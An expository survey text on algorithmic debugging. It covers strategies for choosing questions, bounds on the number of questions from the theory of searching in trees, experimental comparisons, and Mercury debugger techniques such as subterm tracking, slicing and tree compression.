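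### What changed after 2017

According to the 2017 survey, algorithmic debuggers worked badly or not at all on concurrent programs, programs that never finish, and programs that use files or databases.

DDC made progress on the first kind. If a program hangs, the user interrupts it while rr is recording. This leaves a finite recording, which DDC can replay to build a tree. Coeurjoly Lechuga demonstrates this with a quicksort whose `partition` function loops forever. After a few questions, DDC reports the call to `partition`, whose node has inputs but no result. The user has to count the failure to return as a wrong result, which is reasonable here because splitting six numbers should take an instant.

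Files and databases remain difficult to handle. Caballero and colleagues give the example of `getFromDataBasePeopleOlderThan(42)`, a call that returns a list of people. To judge the list, the oracle needs to know what the database contained when the call ran, and the program may have changed it since. Buddha and the Münster Curry debugger offered partial solutions for declarative languages, but there was no general solution.

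Record-and-replay tools solve part of this problem. According to *McFly* (2018), a paper on a debugger for web applications, rr and similar tools record a program's exchanges with its environment but do not recreate the state of that environment. A replay would therefore give the program the same list of people, but the oracle could not search the database for someone missing from the list. Some tools record an entire virtual machine, including any database running inside it, but their recordings are large and moving backwards through them is slow. Coeurjoly Lechuga still listed input and output as an open problem in 2022.

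EDD was the only debugger in the survey that supported concurrency. Caballero, Martin-Martin and colleagues presented its concurrent version in *Declarative debugging of concurrent Erlang programs* (2018) and tested how well it handled larger programs. The 2019 paper on Core Erlang added a proof that, if the user answers correctly, EDD always finds an error and the code it reports is wrong. The proof relies on Erlang processes interacting only through messages, so it does not carry over to languages such as C++ and Java, in which several threads can change the same variable. DDC does not support concurrent programs.

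Some newer work records much the same information without using algorithmic debugging. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, built a recorder for language models that repair Python programs. For each function call, it stores the arguments, the return value, every statement executed and the changes that statement made, and links to the caller and to the calls the function made. A computation tree could be built from these records alone.

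Xiang and colleagues illustrate the recorder's use with a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. A model with the standard Python debugger issued 29 commands without clear progress. With the call records, a model can see that a function named `_cstack` receives two correct arrays and returns a wrong one, and then look inside that call. This is the reasoning behind a buggy node, but the model chooses which calls to inspect, so it is not guaranteed to reach one. Still, adding the recorder to two existing repair agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

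## How the debugger chooses the next question

The debugger can ask about any node that earlier answers have not ruled out, and it will reach a buggy node whichever it picks. The choice affects only how many questions the session takes. To compare strategies, Silva debugs the same small program with each one, needing between 5 and 19 questions.

### The same fault under different strategies

The program adds up the list `[1, 2]`, squares the sum in three ways and checks that the results agree. The third way uses the fact that 3² = (3 × 4)/2 + (3 × 2)/2. The function `sum2` should compute the second term, which is 3, but it adds instead of multiplying, so it computes (3 + 2)/2 and rounds down to 2. The three results are 9, 9 and 8, so the program returns `False`.

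The tree has 27 nodes. The column on the right gives the size of each subtree, and an asterisk marks the invalid nodes.

```
 1 * main = False                               27
 2 * └─ sqrtest [1,2] = False                   26
 3      ├─ test (9,9,8) = False                  1
 4 *    ├─ computs 3 = (9,9,8)                  21
 5      │  ├─ comput1 3 = 9                      2
 6      │  │  └─ square 3 = 9                    1
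 7      │  ├─ comput2 3 = 9                      9
 8      │  │  ├─ listsum [3,3,3] = 9             4
 9      │  │  │  └─ listsum [3,3] = 6            3
10      │  │  │     └─ listsum [3] = 3           2
11      │  │  │        └─ listsum [] = 0         1
12      │  │  └─ list 3 3 = [3,3,3]              4
13      │  │     └─ list 3 2 = [3,3]             3
14      │  │        └─ list 3 1 = [3]            2
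15      │  │           └─ list 3 0 = []          1
16 *    │  └─ comput3 3 = 8                      9
17      │     ├─ listsum [6,2] = 8               3
18      │     │  └─ listsum [2] = 2              2
19      │     │     └─ listsum [] = 0            1
20 *    │     └─ partialsums 3 = [6,2]           5
21      │        ├─ sum1 3 = 6                   2
22      │        │  └─ incr 3 = 4                1
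23 *    │        └─ sum2 3 = 2                   2   buggy
24      │           └─ decr 3 = 2                1
25      └─ listsum [1,2] = 3                     3
26         └─ listsum [2] = 2                    2
27            └─ listsum [] = 0                  1
```

*Single stepping* is the bottom-up order of Shapiro's procedure for wrong results, in which each "yes" removes just one node. Here the debugger asks 19 questions, with 18 answered "yes" before the first "no" at node 23. On average, single stepping goes through about half the tree.

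*Top-down search* starts at the root. When a node is invalid, the debugger asks about its children from left to right until it finds an invalid one, then repeats the process with that node's children. Here it asks 12 questions, about nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 16, 17, 20, 21, 23 and 24. A single "yes" can now remove many nodes, and the one about node 7 removes nine. Maeji and Kanamori's "zooming" variant asks first about children that are recursive calls, so that the programmer can keep thinking about one function. It makes no difference here, because none of the invalid nodes has a recursive call among its children.

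*Heaviest first* is top-down search that takes the child with the largest subtree first. Node 2 has children with subtrees of 1, 21 and 3 nodes. If the fault is equally likely to be at any of these 25 nodes, asking about the children from largest subtree to smallest finds the right subtree after (21 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3)/25 = 1.2 questions on average, compared with an average of two in an arbitrary order. The whole session takes nine questions. Silva broke two ties by taking the node on the left, which was valid both times. Taking the other node each time would have reduced the session to seven questions.

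*Divide-and-query*, also from Shapiro, doesn't follow a path down from the root. The debugger looks for the largest subtree that contains no more than half of the remaining nodes, wherever it is, and asks about the node at its top:

| Nodes left | Half | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13.5 | node 7, subtree of 9 | valid |
| 18 | 9 | node 16, subtree of 9 | invalid |
| 9 | 4.5 | node 17, subtree of 3 | valid |
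| 6 | 3 | node 21, subtree of 2 | valid |
| 4 | 2 | node 23, subtree of 2 | invalid |
| 2 | 1 | node 24, subtree of 1 | valid |

That is six questions. (Silva's printed session asks about node 24 before node 23, which breaks the rule but gives the same count.)

Hirunkitti and Hogger noticed in 1993 that Shapiro's rule doesn't always choose the most even split, because it excludes subtrees with more than half the remaining nodes. With nine nodes left, the rule picks node 17, whose subtree has three nodes, over node 20, whose subtree has five. Asking about node 17 can leave six nodes, while asking about node 20 leaves at most five. Their version removes this limit and picks the subtree whose size is closest to half. It also needs six questions to find this fault.

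A debugger can also let the user choose the order. *The Prolog Debugger and Declarative Programming. Examples* (2020) demonstrates a proof-tree browser in which the user can move to a child or a neighbouring node.

### Learning from earlier answers

The strategies so far use answers only to cut the tree. But several nodes often come from the same function, so an answer about one is also evidence about the others. Davie and Chitil used this evidence in Hat-Delta, a debugger for Haskell. Whenever the oracle judges a node, Hat-Delta also counts the answer for or against the code behind the nodes beneath it. It then prioritizes questions about nodes whose code has the worse record.

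Silva illustrates this with another faulty sorting program. Its `insert` function contains these two rules:

```
insert x (y:ys) | x < y     = x : y : ys
                | otherwise = insert x ys
```

The last rule loses `y`. After some answers, the record for each rule of the program looks like this:

| Rule | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sort []` | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `sort (x:xs)` | 8 | 4 | 1/3 |
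| `insert x []` | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `insert`, when `x < y` | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `insert`, otherwise | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Davie and Chitil tried three ways of reading such a record. Counting the "no" answers would point to `sort (x:xs)`, which is correct code that passes on bad results. Counting the "yes" answers points to the faulty rule, because that rule has none. The share of "no" answers also points to the faulty rule, but only because Hat-Delta assigns a share of 1/2 to a rule with no answers.

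A record can also mislead the debugger. Silva constructs a tree in which, following the counts, the debugger goes through ten valid nodes in a row before it gets back to the fault. He says that top-down search could need fewer questions there.

Silva's own strategies combine the record with the size of subtrees. They are based on the fact that the programmer wants to find faulty code, and several nodes may share the same code. Suppose a program has eight functions, all equally likely to contain the fault, and a faulty function always returns a wrong result. A subtree of three nodes from three functions then contains the fault with probability 3/8, while a larger subtree of four nodes from only two functions contains it with probability 2/8.

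In practice a faulty function sometimes returns a correct result, so a "yes" reduces suspicion without removing it. In *divide by YES and query*, each node weighs 1 divided by the number of valid results on record for its function, and each function starts with one. The debugger then looks for the subtree closest to half of the total weight. On the 27-node tree it proceeds as follows:

1. All weights are 1 at the start, so the debugger asks about node 7, as before. The node is valid. Its subtree contained four calls of `listsum`, so that function now has five valid results on record, and each of its six remaining calls weighs 1/5.
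2. The remaining weight is 13.2. The subtree of node 16 weighs 6.6, exactly half. The node is invalid.
3. Half of 6.6 is 3.3. Node 20's subtree weighs 5 and node 21's weighs 2, which is closer. Node 21 is valid.
4. Half of the remaining 4.6 is 2.3, and node 23's subtree weighs 2. The node is invalid.
5. Node 24 is valid, which leaves node 23.

This saves the question about `listsum [6,2]`, because `listsum` has already worked four times. But if the debugger keeps a separate record for each of the two equations that define `listsum`, steps 3 and 4 both become ties, and choosing differently at either step brings the number of questions back to six.

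Silva also proposed *dynamic weighting search*, which combines such records with marks the programmer can put on the wrong part of a result. If a share p of the n answers about a function were "no", the function's weight is p − 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n. The subtracted term discounts small samples. Three "no" answers out of six give a weight of 0.34, but one out of two gives only 0.02. The term is zero when all the answers agree, so a function whose only answer was "no" gets the highest possible weight, 1.

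### How many questions halving can take

If every question could cut the tree exactly in half, finding the fault among n nodes would take about log₂ n questions. Such a cut is not always possible, and the number of extra questions a session can take depends on b, the largest number of children of any node.

Suppose a tree has n nodes, each with at most b children, and a walk starts at the root and always moves to the child with the largest subtree. Let u be the last node on this walk whose subtree contains more than b/(b+1) of the n nodes, and let v be the next node. The subtree of v contains at most b/(b+1) of the nodes, since u was the last to exceed that. It also contains at least about 1/(b+1) of them, because the nodes beneath u are divided among at most b children and v has the largest share. A "yes" about v removes its subtree and a "no" removes everything else, so either answer removes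 at least about 1/(b+1) of the tree.

Hirunkitti and Hogger's version takes the most even split there is, so it does at least as well as asking about v. After k answers, at most about n × (b/(b+1))ᵏ nodes remain. This falls to one when

k = log₂ n / log₂((b+1)/b).

*Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (Courtiel, Dorbec and Lecoq, 2023) proves that this upper bound holds even with rounding. Git bisect searches a project's history for the change that introduced a bug. It looks for a bad version whose direct predecessors are all good, which corresponds to a buggy node, and like divide-and-query, it picks the most even split. Since log₂(1 + 1/b) is at least 1/b, the bound is at most b × log₂ n, the figure usually given for divide-and-query. For b = 2 the bound is 1.71 × log₂ n, and for large b it approaches 0.69 × b × log₂ n.

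Silva calls b the average branching factor, but the bound holds only if b is the maximum. If the faulty node has 100 children, the oracle has to judge all of them valid, which takes at least 100 questions however narrow the rest of the tree is.

Among trees of 100 nodes, the most questions the debugger may need ranges from seven for a chain to 99 for a star. In a chain, where each node has at most one child, the debugger can ask about the middle node and discard half the chain whatever the answer. In a star, where the root has 99 children and all of them are leaves, each "yes" removes only one leaf, so the debugger has to ask about all 99 if the root is at fault. Silva's text reverses these two cases.

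Top-down search may ask about up to b children at each level, so its worst case for a tree of depth d is about b × d questions. This is lower than divide-and-query's b × log₂ n when d is below log₂ n. Silva therefore tried a hybrid that uses heaviest first for these shallow trees and Hirunkitti and Hogger's version of divide-and-query for the rest. It performed almost the same as divide-and-query alone, because real computation trees are nearly always deeper than log₂ n. Top-down search is more practical when the tree is too big for memory, because it can work with the top few levels, whereas divide-and-query needs the size of every subtree.

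### Optimal divide-and-query

Insa and Silva showed that divide-and-query, which researchers had considered optimal for almost 30 years, sometimes picks a worse node than it could. They argued that a debugger should balance the remaining questions rather than the nodes. A node the oracle has already judged needs no further question, so it should not count on either side of the split.

For a candidate node, *Down* is the number of nodes beneath it, and *Up* is the number of nodes outside its subtree, excluding the root if the oracle has already called it invalid. The debugger asks about the node whose Up and Down are closest.

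This changes nothing in an ordinary session, where the root is known to be invalid. If the tree has n nodes and the candidate's subtree has s nodes, then Down is s − 1 and Up is n − s − 1. The two are equal when s is n/2, which is already the target in Hirunkitti and Hogger's version. The result differs when nobody has judged the root, as can happen in debuggers that start asking questions before they have finished building the tree. Up is then n − s, and the best subtree size is (n + 1)/2.

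In a chain of three nodes with an unjudged root, the fault may be at any of the three, or there may be none. The older rule allows either the middle node or the bottom one, because their subtrees, of two nodes and one, are equally close to half of three. If the debugger starts in the middle, it needs two questions in all four cases. If it starts at the bottom, it needs one, two, three or three, an average of 2.25. The new rule always picks the middle.

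Insa and Silva also let nodes have different weights to represent how likely each is to be faulty. MacLarty had done something similar in the Mercury debugger, which distinguishes 13 types of node. A recursive function that takes other functions as arguments might get a higher weight than a simple base case. A weight of zero means that the node cannot be faulty, though the nodes beneath it can.

With unequal weights, however, leaving out the judged node can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a node R, known to be invalid, has one child, A, which has one child, B. The fault has a 10% chance of being in R, 50% in A and 40% in B.

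- For A, Down is 40 and Up is 0, a difference of 40.
- For B, Down is 0 and Up is 50, a difference of 50.

The rule therefore picks A. The session then ends after one question if R is at fault and after two otherwise, an average of 1.9. Starting with B ends it after one question in 40% of cases and after two in the rest, an average of 1.6. The rule makes the worse choice because R still has a 10% chance of being the buggy node, even though the debugger doesn't need to ask about it again. Insa and Silva prove that their algorithm always finds the node with the smallest difference between Up and Down, but this does not guarantee the fewest questions.

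A rule that balances the probabilities themselves would pick B, because its answer is less predictable (40% to 60%, against 90% to 10% for A). *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs* (Shchekotykhin, 2014) applies this principle to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each solution is a set of facts. Its debugger starts with a list of possible explanations for the fault and estimates of how likely each one is. It asks the question whose answer should provide the most information, then updates the estimates with Bayes' rule. Without estimates, it can use questions that split the list in half.

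### What the theory of searching in trees adds

Mathematicians have studied the same problem, without reference to debugging, as a search for a marked node in a tree. The searcher picks an edge and asks which side of it the node is on. Asking whether a node is valid is equivalent to asking about the edge between it and its parent. If the answer is "no", the search continues below the edge; otherwise it continues in the rest of the tree. A computation tree can contain several buggy nodes rather than one, but each answer shrinks the tree in the same way, so worst-case guarantees also apply to debugging.

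The smallest number of questions that always suffices is called the tree's *edge ranking*. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (Giliberti, Hajiaghayi and Yun, 2026) defines it by giving every edge a positive whole number, so that any two edges with the same number have a higher-numbered edge between them. The edge ranking is the lowest possible value of the highest number used. The searcher always asks about the highest-numbered edge that is left. A chain of eight nodes has seven edges, which can be numbered 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, so three questions suffice. In a star, no edge lies between any two others, so all the numbers must differ.

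Divide-and-query does not always achieve this minimum. Suppose an invalid root has four children, of which three are leaves and the fourth is the first node in a chain of eight. The tree has 12 nodes, and asking about the chain node whose subtree has six splits it most evenly. Up and Down are both five there, so Insa and Silva's version asks the same question. If the answer is "yes", the root still has four children, and clearing them can take four more questions, five in total. Asking about the top of the chain splits the tree less evenly, into eight nodes and four, but then three more questions are enough whatever the answer, so the total is at most four. If all 12 nodes are equally likely to be at fault, both choices lead to the same average of 3.75 questions.

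On the 27-node tree, by contrast, no strategy can guarantee finding the fault in fewer than six questions. The most even first question, about node 7 or node 16, can leave 18 nodes, and four more questions can distinguish only 16 cases. Divide-and-query never needs more than six questions on this tree. Divide by YES and query finished in five because of where the fault happened to be, not because it guarantees fewer questions.

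A debugger could compute the strategy with the best guarantee quickly. By 2001, Lam and Yue had published an algorithm that finds an optimal edge ranking in time proportional to the size of the tree, a problem researchers had at first suspected was intractable. According to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), other researchers later rediscovered such algorithms while working on search. The problem becomes harder if some questions take longer to answer than others. *On the Tree Search Problem with Non-uniform Costs* (Cicalese, Keszegh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of finding a buggy module when some modules take longer to check. It proves that minimising the worst-case total time is then NP-complete, even if only one node in the tree has more than two neighbours. This means that no known algorithm does it efficiently for all trees.

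Programmers probably care more about the average session than the worst one, but minimizing the average number of questions is also hard. *On the Complexity of Searching in Trees* (Jacobs, Cicalese and colleagues, 2009) proves that the problem is NP-complete when some nodes are more likely than others to be the target, even in trees where no two nodes are more than four edges apart. *Average Case Graph Searching in Non-Uniform Cost Models* (2026) extends the result to questions of unequal cost. *Tight Approximation Bounds on a Simple Algorithm for Minimum Average Search* (Høgemo, 2024) describes the difficulty as unknown when all nodes are equally likely and all questions have equal cost.

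Jacobs and colleagues showed that always taking the most even split needs, on average, at most twice as many questions as the best possible strategy. Later work reduced this factor to 1.62, and Høgemo reduced it to 1.5. This bound cannot be improved, because the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1.5 on some weighted trees. It applies to strategies that split the total probability evenly, so it covers Hirunkitti and Hogger's version when all nodes are equally likely, but not the Up and Down rule with unequal weights.

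These guarantees depend on the computation being a tree. Some debuggers, such as those for Datalog, use graphs in which several nodes can share a child. Courtiel and colleagues construct graphs of this kind where always choosing the most even split can take 511 questions, although ten well-chosen questions would always be enough.

### Results on 28 Java programs

Insa and Silva compared 11 strategies on 28 Java programs, whose trees had between five and 4,619 nodes. They treated each node of each tree in turn as the buggy one and had a program answer the questions as an oracle would. They then averaged the number of questions over all sessions and expressed it as a percentage of the number of nodes in the tree.

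The table shows seven of the strategies. The last two columns convert the percentages for Integral, the smallest program, and Cglib, a large one, back into average numbers of questions.

| Strategy | Average share of nodes asked | Integral (5 nodes) | Cglib (1,216 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal divide-and-query | 13.34% | 2.7 | 23 |
| Hirunkitti and Hogger's version | 13.66% | 2.7 | 23 |
| Shapiro's divide-and-query | 14.58% | 2.8 | 28 |
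| Heaviest first | 16.41% | 3.0 | 31 |
| Hat-Delta, share of "no" answers | 20.92% | 3.0 | 75 |
| Top-down search | 20.98% | 3.0 | 80 |
| Single stepping | 51.19% | 3.3 | 609 |

The average percentages understate the differences for large programs, because every program counts equally and even the best strategy has to ask about a large share of the nodes in a tiny tree. Six of the 28 trees have fewer than 20 nodes, and they account for more than half of the 13.34%. Without them the figure would be about 8%. On Cglib, top-down search needs more than three times as many questions as optimal divide-and-query, which matters much more to a programmer than a difference of a fraction of a question on Integral.

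The optimal version's lead over Hirunkitti and Hogger's is small, and more than four fifths of it comes from two programs, Romanic and SpaceLimits. The lead also depends on how the sessions began. Single stepping on Integral should take one to five questions depending on where the fault is, which averages three. The published figure, 55.56%, fits only if one adds a sixth case, in which nothing is wrong and all five questions are necessary, and then divides the average by six instead of five. The simulated sessions therefore began without the root marked as invalid. A programmer who has just seen a wrong result knows that the root is invalid, and with equal weights the two versions then follow the same rule.

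The experiment's design also favours strategies based on subtree size, because it makes every node equally likely to be buggy, as divide-and-query assumes. A real fault is in the code and can make many calls to it go wrong, so a "no" about one call to a function is a reason to suspect its other calls. In the experiment, only one node was buggy at a time, chosen without regard to its function, so a "no" about one call gave no reason to suspect the others. Unsurprisingly, Hat-Delta barely improved on top-down search, and the experiment cannot show how much it would gain on real faults.

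Silva gives the time to find a bug as q × t, where q is the number of questions and t is the average time to answer one. The experiment measured only q, and no person answered any of the questions. Divide-and-query may well increase t, because it jumps between unrelated parts of the computation, and the programmer has to work out each time what the function is supposed to do.

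## What a question costs, and how to ask fewer and easier ones

Caballero and colleagues approximate the total time of a debugging session as

T = B + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

where B is the time to build the tree, q is the number of questions, and t₁ to t_q are the times it takes to answer each one.

Suppose the tree takes one minute to build. Under one strategy, the programmer answers six questions about unrelated parts of the program. Each takes five minutes, mostly to work out what the routine is for, so the session takes 31 minutes. Under another strategy, the programmer answers twelve questions about one routine and the routines it calls. The first takes five minutes and the other eleven take one minute each, so the session takes 17 minutes despite having twice as many questions.

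*Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs* (MacLarty, 2005) compares a session of one two-hour question with a session of 120 one-minute questions. Without interruptions, they take equally long. But a programmer who has to stop halfway through the two-hour question must later recall everything they had worked out, while a programmer answering the short questions can go on to the next easy one. After using the Mercury debugger on real bugs, MacLarty concluded that making questions easier mattered more than reducing their number.

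Two of those bugs were in the debugger itself. Divide-and-query found them in eleven and eight questions. When MacLarty repeated the sessions with top-down search, they took twelve and five. Top-down search needed fewer questions for the second bug because the tree was shallow, and its questions for the first were shorter on average. Its questions also followed the order in which the program ran, while divide-and-query often jumped between unrelated parts of the code. MacLarty found these jumps manageable in familiar code but thought they could make the questions almost impossible to answer in unfamiliar code.

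### Questions that are too long to read

The Mercury debugger once asked a question more than 1,400 lines long while debugging a compiler. MacLarty describes a session on the Mercury compiler, a program of over 300,000 lines, that began with a question of more than 1,800 lines. The compiler had crashed on a test program when the user switched on an optimisation. The question contained the compiler's descriptions of a routine before and after the optimisation, and the debugger asked whether the second was right.

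The user could answer only because the optimisation should not have changed this routine, so the two descriptions should have been identical. The user saved both to files and compared them with `diff`, a program that lists the differences between files. The only difference was that part of a variable had the value 42 in the first description and no value yet in the second.

A debugger can make large values easier to read. In Mercury's debugger, the user can browse a value like folders on a disk. The debugger can also display a search tree as a table of keys and values, because the programmer usually cares about the tree's contents rather than its arrangement. The user can open the table in a web browser and search the text, although some of the files this required exceeded 100 megabytes. MacLarty suggested that debuggers could also give priority to questions below a certain length and show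 only what had changed since the previous question.

### Answers other than yes and no

Some questions have no good yes-or-no answer. MacLarty gives the example of `merge`, a routine that combines two sorted lists into one:

```
merge([3, 2, 1], [4, 5, 6]) = [3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6]
```

The first list isn't sorted, so the programmer never decided what `merge` should do with it. If the programmer answers "no", the debugger will search the calls beneath `merge`, although the fault is in whatever produced the unsorted list. Answering "yes" would send the search in the right direction, but the programmer would have to claim that this result was intended.

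The right answer is *inadmissible*, which Luís Moniz Pereira introduced in 1986 and which is the third mark in Naish's later scheme. The debugger discards the call and everything beneath it, and continues the search elsewhere. In the 2005 version of the Mercury debugger, "inadmissible" removed the same nodes as "yes" and affected only the final report. MacLarty pointed out that the debugger could also discard every call that ran after `merge` started, because those calls cannot have produced `merge`'s input.

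The programmer may also not know the answer. When a user of the Mercury debugger skips a question, the debugger looks for a different one and returns to skipped questions only when no others are left. If the programmer still can't answer, the search may end without a definite result. For example, if an invalid node has one child and the programmer can't tell whether the child is correct, the fault could be in either the node or the child's subtree.

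Skipping questions helped in a session debugging a part of the Mercury compiler that checks whether programs will finish. The user skipped five questions and answered "no" to five, "yes" to twelve and "inadmissible" to three. The session took about an hour, and no question took more than a few minutes, because the user skipped the ones that looked harder. The bug was spread over several routines, and the debugger reported only one of them, but that report led the user to the rest.

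Finally, the programmer can declare a routine or a whole module *trusted*, so the debugger doesn't ask about it. Mercury's debugger trusts the standard library by default, which avoids questions such as whether 2 + 2 should be 4.

Caballero and colleagues describe the debugger as marking trusted calls valid, but doing so can hide a fault. Suppose a program passes a faulty function to the library routine `map`, which applies it to every element of a list. In Mercury's tree, the calls to the faulty function appear beneath the call to `map`, so marking `map` valid would remove them. Mercury's debugger therefore skips the question about `map` but keeps searching beneath it.

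Of the 14 debuggers in the survey, twelve let the user trust code, ten accept "don't know" and only four accept "inadmissible".

### Following a wrong value to its origin

A programmer who rejects a result usually knows which part of it is wrong. MacLarty gives the example of a routine that returns the date and amount of a loan payment. If the amount is right and the date is wrong, a plain "no" may lead to a question about how the program calculated the amount. In the Mercury debugger, the user can mark the date instead, and the next question is about the routine that produced it. MacLarty calls this *subterm dependency tracking*, where a subterm is a part of a larger value.

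To trace a marked value, the debugger examines the code that ran in the current call and finds the step that supplied the value. There are three possibilities:

- The code in this call created the value, so the debugger has found its origin.
- Another routine returned the value, so the debugger moves down to that call.
- The value arrived as an argument, so the debugger moves up to the caller.

In the last two cases, it repeats the process in the new call. This is easier in Mercury than in most languages because the compiler records which step gives each variable its value.

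Silva applies tracking to the 27-node tree from the comparison of strategies, in which a program squares 3 in three ways and gets 9, 9 and 8. These are the nodes that matter:

```
sqrtest [1,2] = False
├─ test (9,9,8) = False
└─ computs 3 = (9,9,8)
   └─ comput3 3 = 8
      ├─ listsum [6,2] = 8
      └─ partialsums 3 = [6,2]
         └─ sum2 3 = 2
```

The session starts as a top-down search, and the programmer answers "no" for `main` and `sqrtest`. The third question is whether `test (9,9,8)` should return `False`. It should, because the numbers differ, but the programmer marks the 8, which should have been 9. The debugger moves up to `sqrtest`, then down through `computs` and `comput3` to `listsum [6,2]`, which added 6 and 2. That addition is correct, but `comput3 3 = 8` and `partialsums 3 = [6,2]` are not. The programmer marks the 2 in the list, and the debugger goes directly to `sum2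 3 = 2`, the buggy node. The answer to one more question confirms that its only child is valid.

That makes eight questions, compared with twelve for top-down search alone and six for divide-and-query. But after the third question, all but the last are about the 8 or the 2 that went into it, so the programmer doesn't have to keep working out what unrelated parts of the program do.

Tracking saved much more effort in the compiler session that began with an 1,800-line question. The user marked the part of the description that had changed, and the next question was 13 lines long. It concerned a routine that had worked correctly on a wrong input. The user marked that input, which led to a third question, about a routine that combines two tables and should give priority to the second. It had given priority to the first, so the user answered "no" and the debugger reported the routine as faulty.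 At that point, 3,865 of the 3,896 recorded events were still under suspicion, so tracking had helped by leading to the right question rather than by narrowing the search much.

MacLarty repeated the session with divide-and-query, which took seven questions. All except the last needed more than a hundred lines to display. The second question was 184 lines long and was about a helper routine with no useful comments. MacLarty thought someone who didn't know the code would find it almost impossible to answer.

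The debugger reported a routine that was correct but called a recently changed library routine containing a copy-and-paste mistake. Since the debugger trusted the library, it reported the caller instead. The user still found the mistake, because the reported routine made only this one call.

Tracking can also take the programmer through every step of a program. Silva shows this with two functions:

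```
f x = g (k (g x))
g x = j (i (h x))
```

The other functions, `h`, `i`, `j` and `k`, each add 1 to their input. The call `f 1` returns 8, and the tree has ten nodes. Suppose the fault is in the first call of `g`, which returns 4. The programmer marks the 8, and the debugger traces it to `j 7 = 8`. This call is correct, but the programmer marks the 7 because `j` should have received a different number. That leads to `i 6 = 7`, and the search continues back through the additions until the programmer has answered questions about all ten nodes. Top-down search would need at most seven questions.

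It isn't always clear what to mark. If a routine that needs a sorted list receives `[1, 3, 2]`, the programmer could mark the 3, the 2 or the list structure that puts them in this order. Marking the 3 leads to the code that first produced it, which may have nothing to do with the sorting. MacLarty recommends marking the number if it shouldn't be in the list at all, and the list structure if only the order is wrong.

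In the 2005 debugger, a programmer who marked a value also asserted that the result was invalid or the call inadmissible, so one who only suspected a value could not find its origin without committing to an answer. MacLarty suggested treating marks as hints. A patch posted to the Mercury developers' mailing list under the title *for review* proposed replacing the `mark` command with `track`, which only looks for where the value came from.

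### Removing steps that could not have affected the value

Tracking a marked value changes which node the debugger asks about next. The marked value can also be used to shrink the tree. *Combining Algorithmic Debugging and Program Slicing* (Silva and Chitil, 2006) uses slicing to remove every node that could not have influenced that value.

In the 27-node tree, the third way of computing the square produced the 8. The other two, `comput1` and `comput2`, produced the two 9s and had no effect on the 8. When the programmer marks the 8, the debugger can therefore remove both calls and everything beneath them, eleven nodes in all, without asking about any.

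Silva and Chitil define one step as influencing another if the program cannot reach the second without carrying out the first. Testing this directly would require considering every way the program could have been evaluated, and there may be infinitely many, so their method uses only the record of the actual run and keeps any step that might have been necessary. It may keep some irrelevant steps, but they prove that it never removes one that influenced the marked value.

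The programmer can mark part of a result, part of an argument or the name of the function. Marking the name means the program should not have called the function. A more precise mark lets the debugger remove more nodes.

Caballero and colleagues also suggest slicing the code that a debugger reports. A buggy node points to a whole routine, and slicing can remove any lines that didn't run in the faulty call. EDD, the Erlang debugger, can instead go on to ask about smaller pieces of the routine, such as its branches. This locates the fault more precisely, but it adds questions, and the programmer has to know what each piece should do.

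### Changing the tree before asking

A debugger can also save questions by changing the tree itself. Davie and Chitil's *tree compression* merges recursive calls that use the same code. Caballero and colleagues illustrate it with a function that joins two lists:

```
append [] y = y
append (x:xs) y = x : append xs y
```

The call `append [1,2,3,4] [5,6]` produces a chain of five nodes. The first four use the second rule and the last uses the first rule. If any of the first four is buggy, the second rule is at fault, so the debugger can merge them:

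```
append [1,2,3,4] [5,6]     second rule
└─ append [] [5,6]         first rule
```

If the top result is known to be wrong, the programmer has to answer only one question, whether joining an empty list and `[5,6]` should give `[5,6]`. If it should, the second rule is faulty; otherwise, the first rule is. Finding the buggy node in the original chain can take three questions.

Compression can also add questions. Suppose `total` adds up the cost of eight orders. Each call prices the first order with `cost`, then calls `total` on any remaining orders. The eight calls to `total` each make one call to `cost`, so the tree has 16 nodes. Divide-and-query can halve this tree after every answer, so it needs four questions. Compression merges the calls to `total` into one node with eight calls to `cost` beneath it. If `total` is at fault, the programmer must now approve all eight prices.

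Insa, Silva and Tomás showed in 2013 that it is generally best to compress only some parts of a tree, and that the best parts to compress depend on the strategy. They proposed an algorithm that chooses them during the session. Caballero and colleagues report this finding, but still recommend compression for every debugger because it removes unnecessary questions "at no cost". That claim is true only if the debugger compresses selectively.

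*Loop expansion* has the opposite effect. If the programmer had written `total` as a loop, the tree would have the same shape as the compressed one, with eight calls to `cost` beneath a single node. Converting the loop into a function that calls itself produces the 16-node tree, so the search again takes four questions instead of up to eight. The questions may be harder, though, because the programmer now has to judge, for example, whether the last four orders should cost 210 in total.

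Loop expansion changes the program before the debugger builds the tree. *Tree balancing* groups sibling nodes in a tree that already exists. Suppose an invalid root has four children, none of which has children of its own:

```
root                      root
├─ A                      ├─ projection
├─ B                      │  ├─ A
├─ C                      │  └─ B
└─ D                      └─ projection
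                             ├─ C
                             └─ D
```

A *projection node* represents the combined effect of the nodes beneath it and has no code of its own. Confirming that everything beneath the root is correct takes four questions in the left tree and two in the right, one for each projection node. If the first projection node is invalid, a question about A shows whether the fault is in A or B. If all five original nodes are equally likely to be at fault, balancing reduces the average from 2.8 questions to 2.4 and the maximum from four to three.

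A question about a projection node covers several calls at once. It can be easy to answer if the calls update the same value, such as a bank balance, because the programmer only has to check the balance after the last call. If the calls are unrelated, the programmer still has to check each result, so asking fewer questions may not save time.

When all the nodes beneath a projection node use the same rule, the debugger can remove them, because that rule must be at fault whichever of them is buggy. Caballero and colleagues call the result a *collapse node*.

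Few debuggers had adopted these changes by 2017. Hat used compression, the debugger for the language Maude used balancing, and HDJ used both. DDJ was the only one of the 14 that also expanded loops.

### Why few programmers use these debuggers

Insa and Silva wrote in *A Generalized Model for Algorithmic Debugging* (2015) that algorithmic debugging was present in practically all mature programming languages. But two years later, Silva, Caballero and Riesco acknowledged in a survey that almost no programmers had heard of it.

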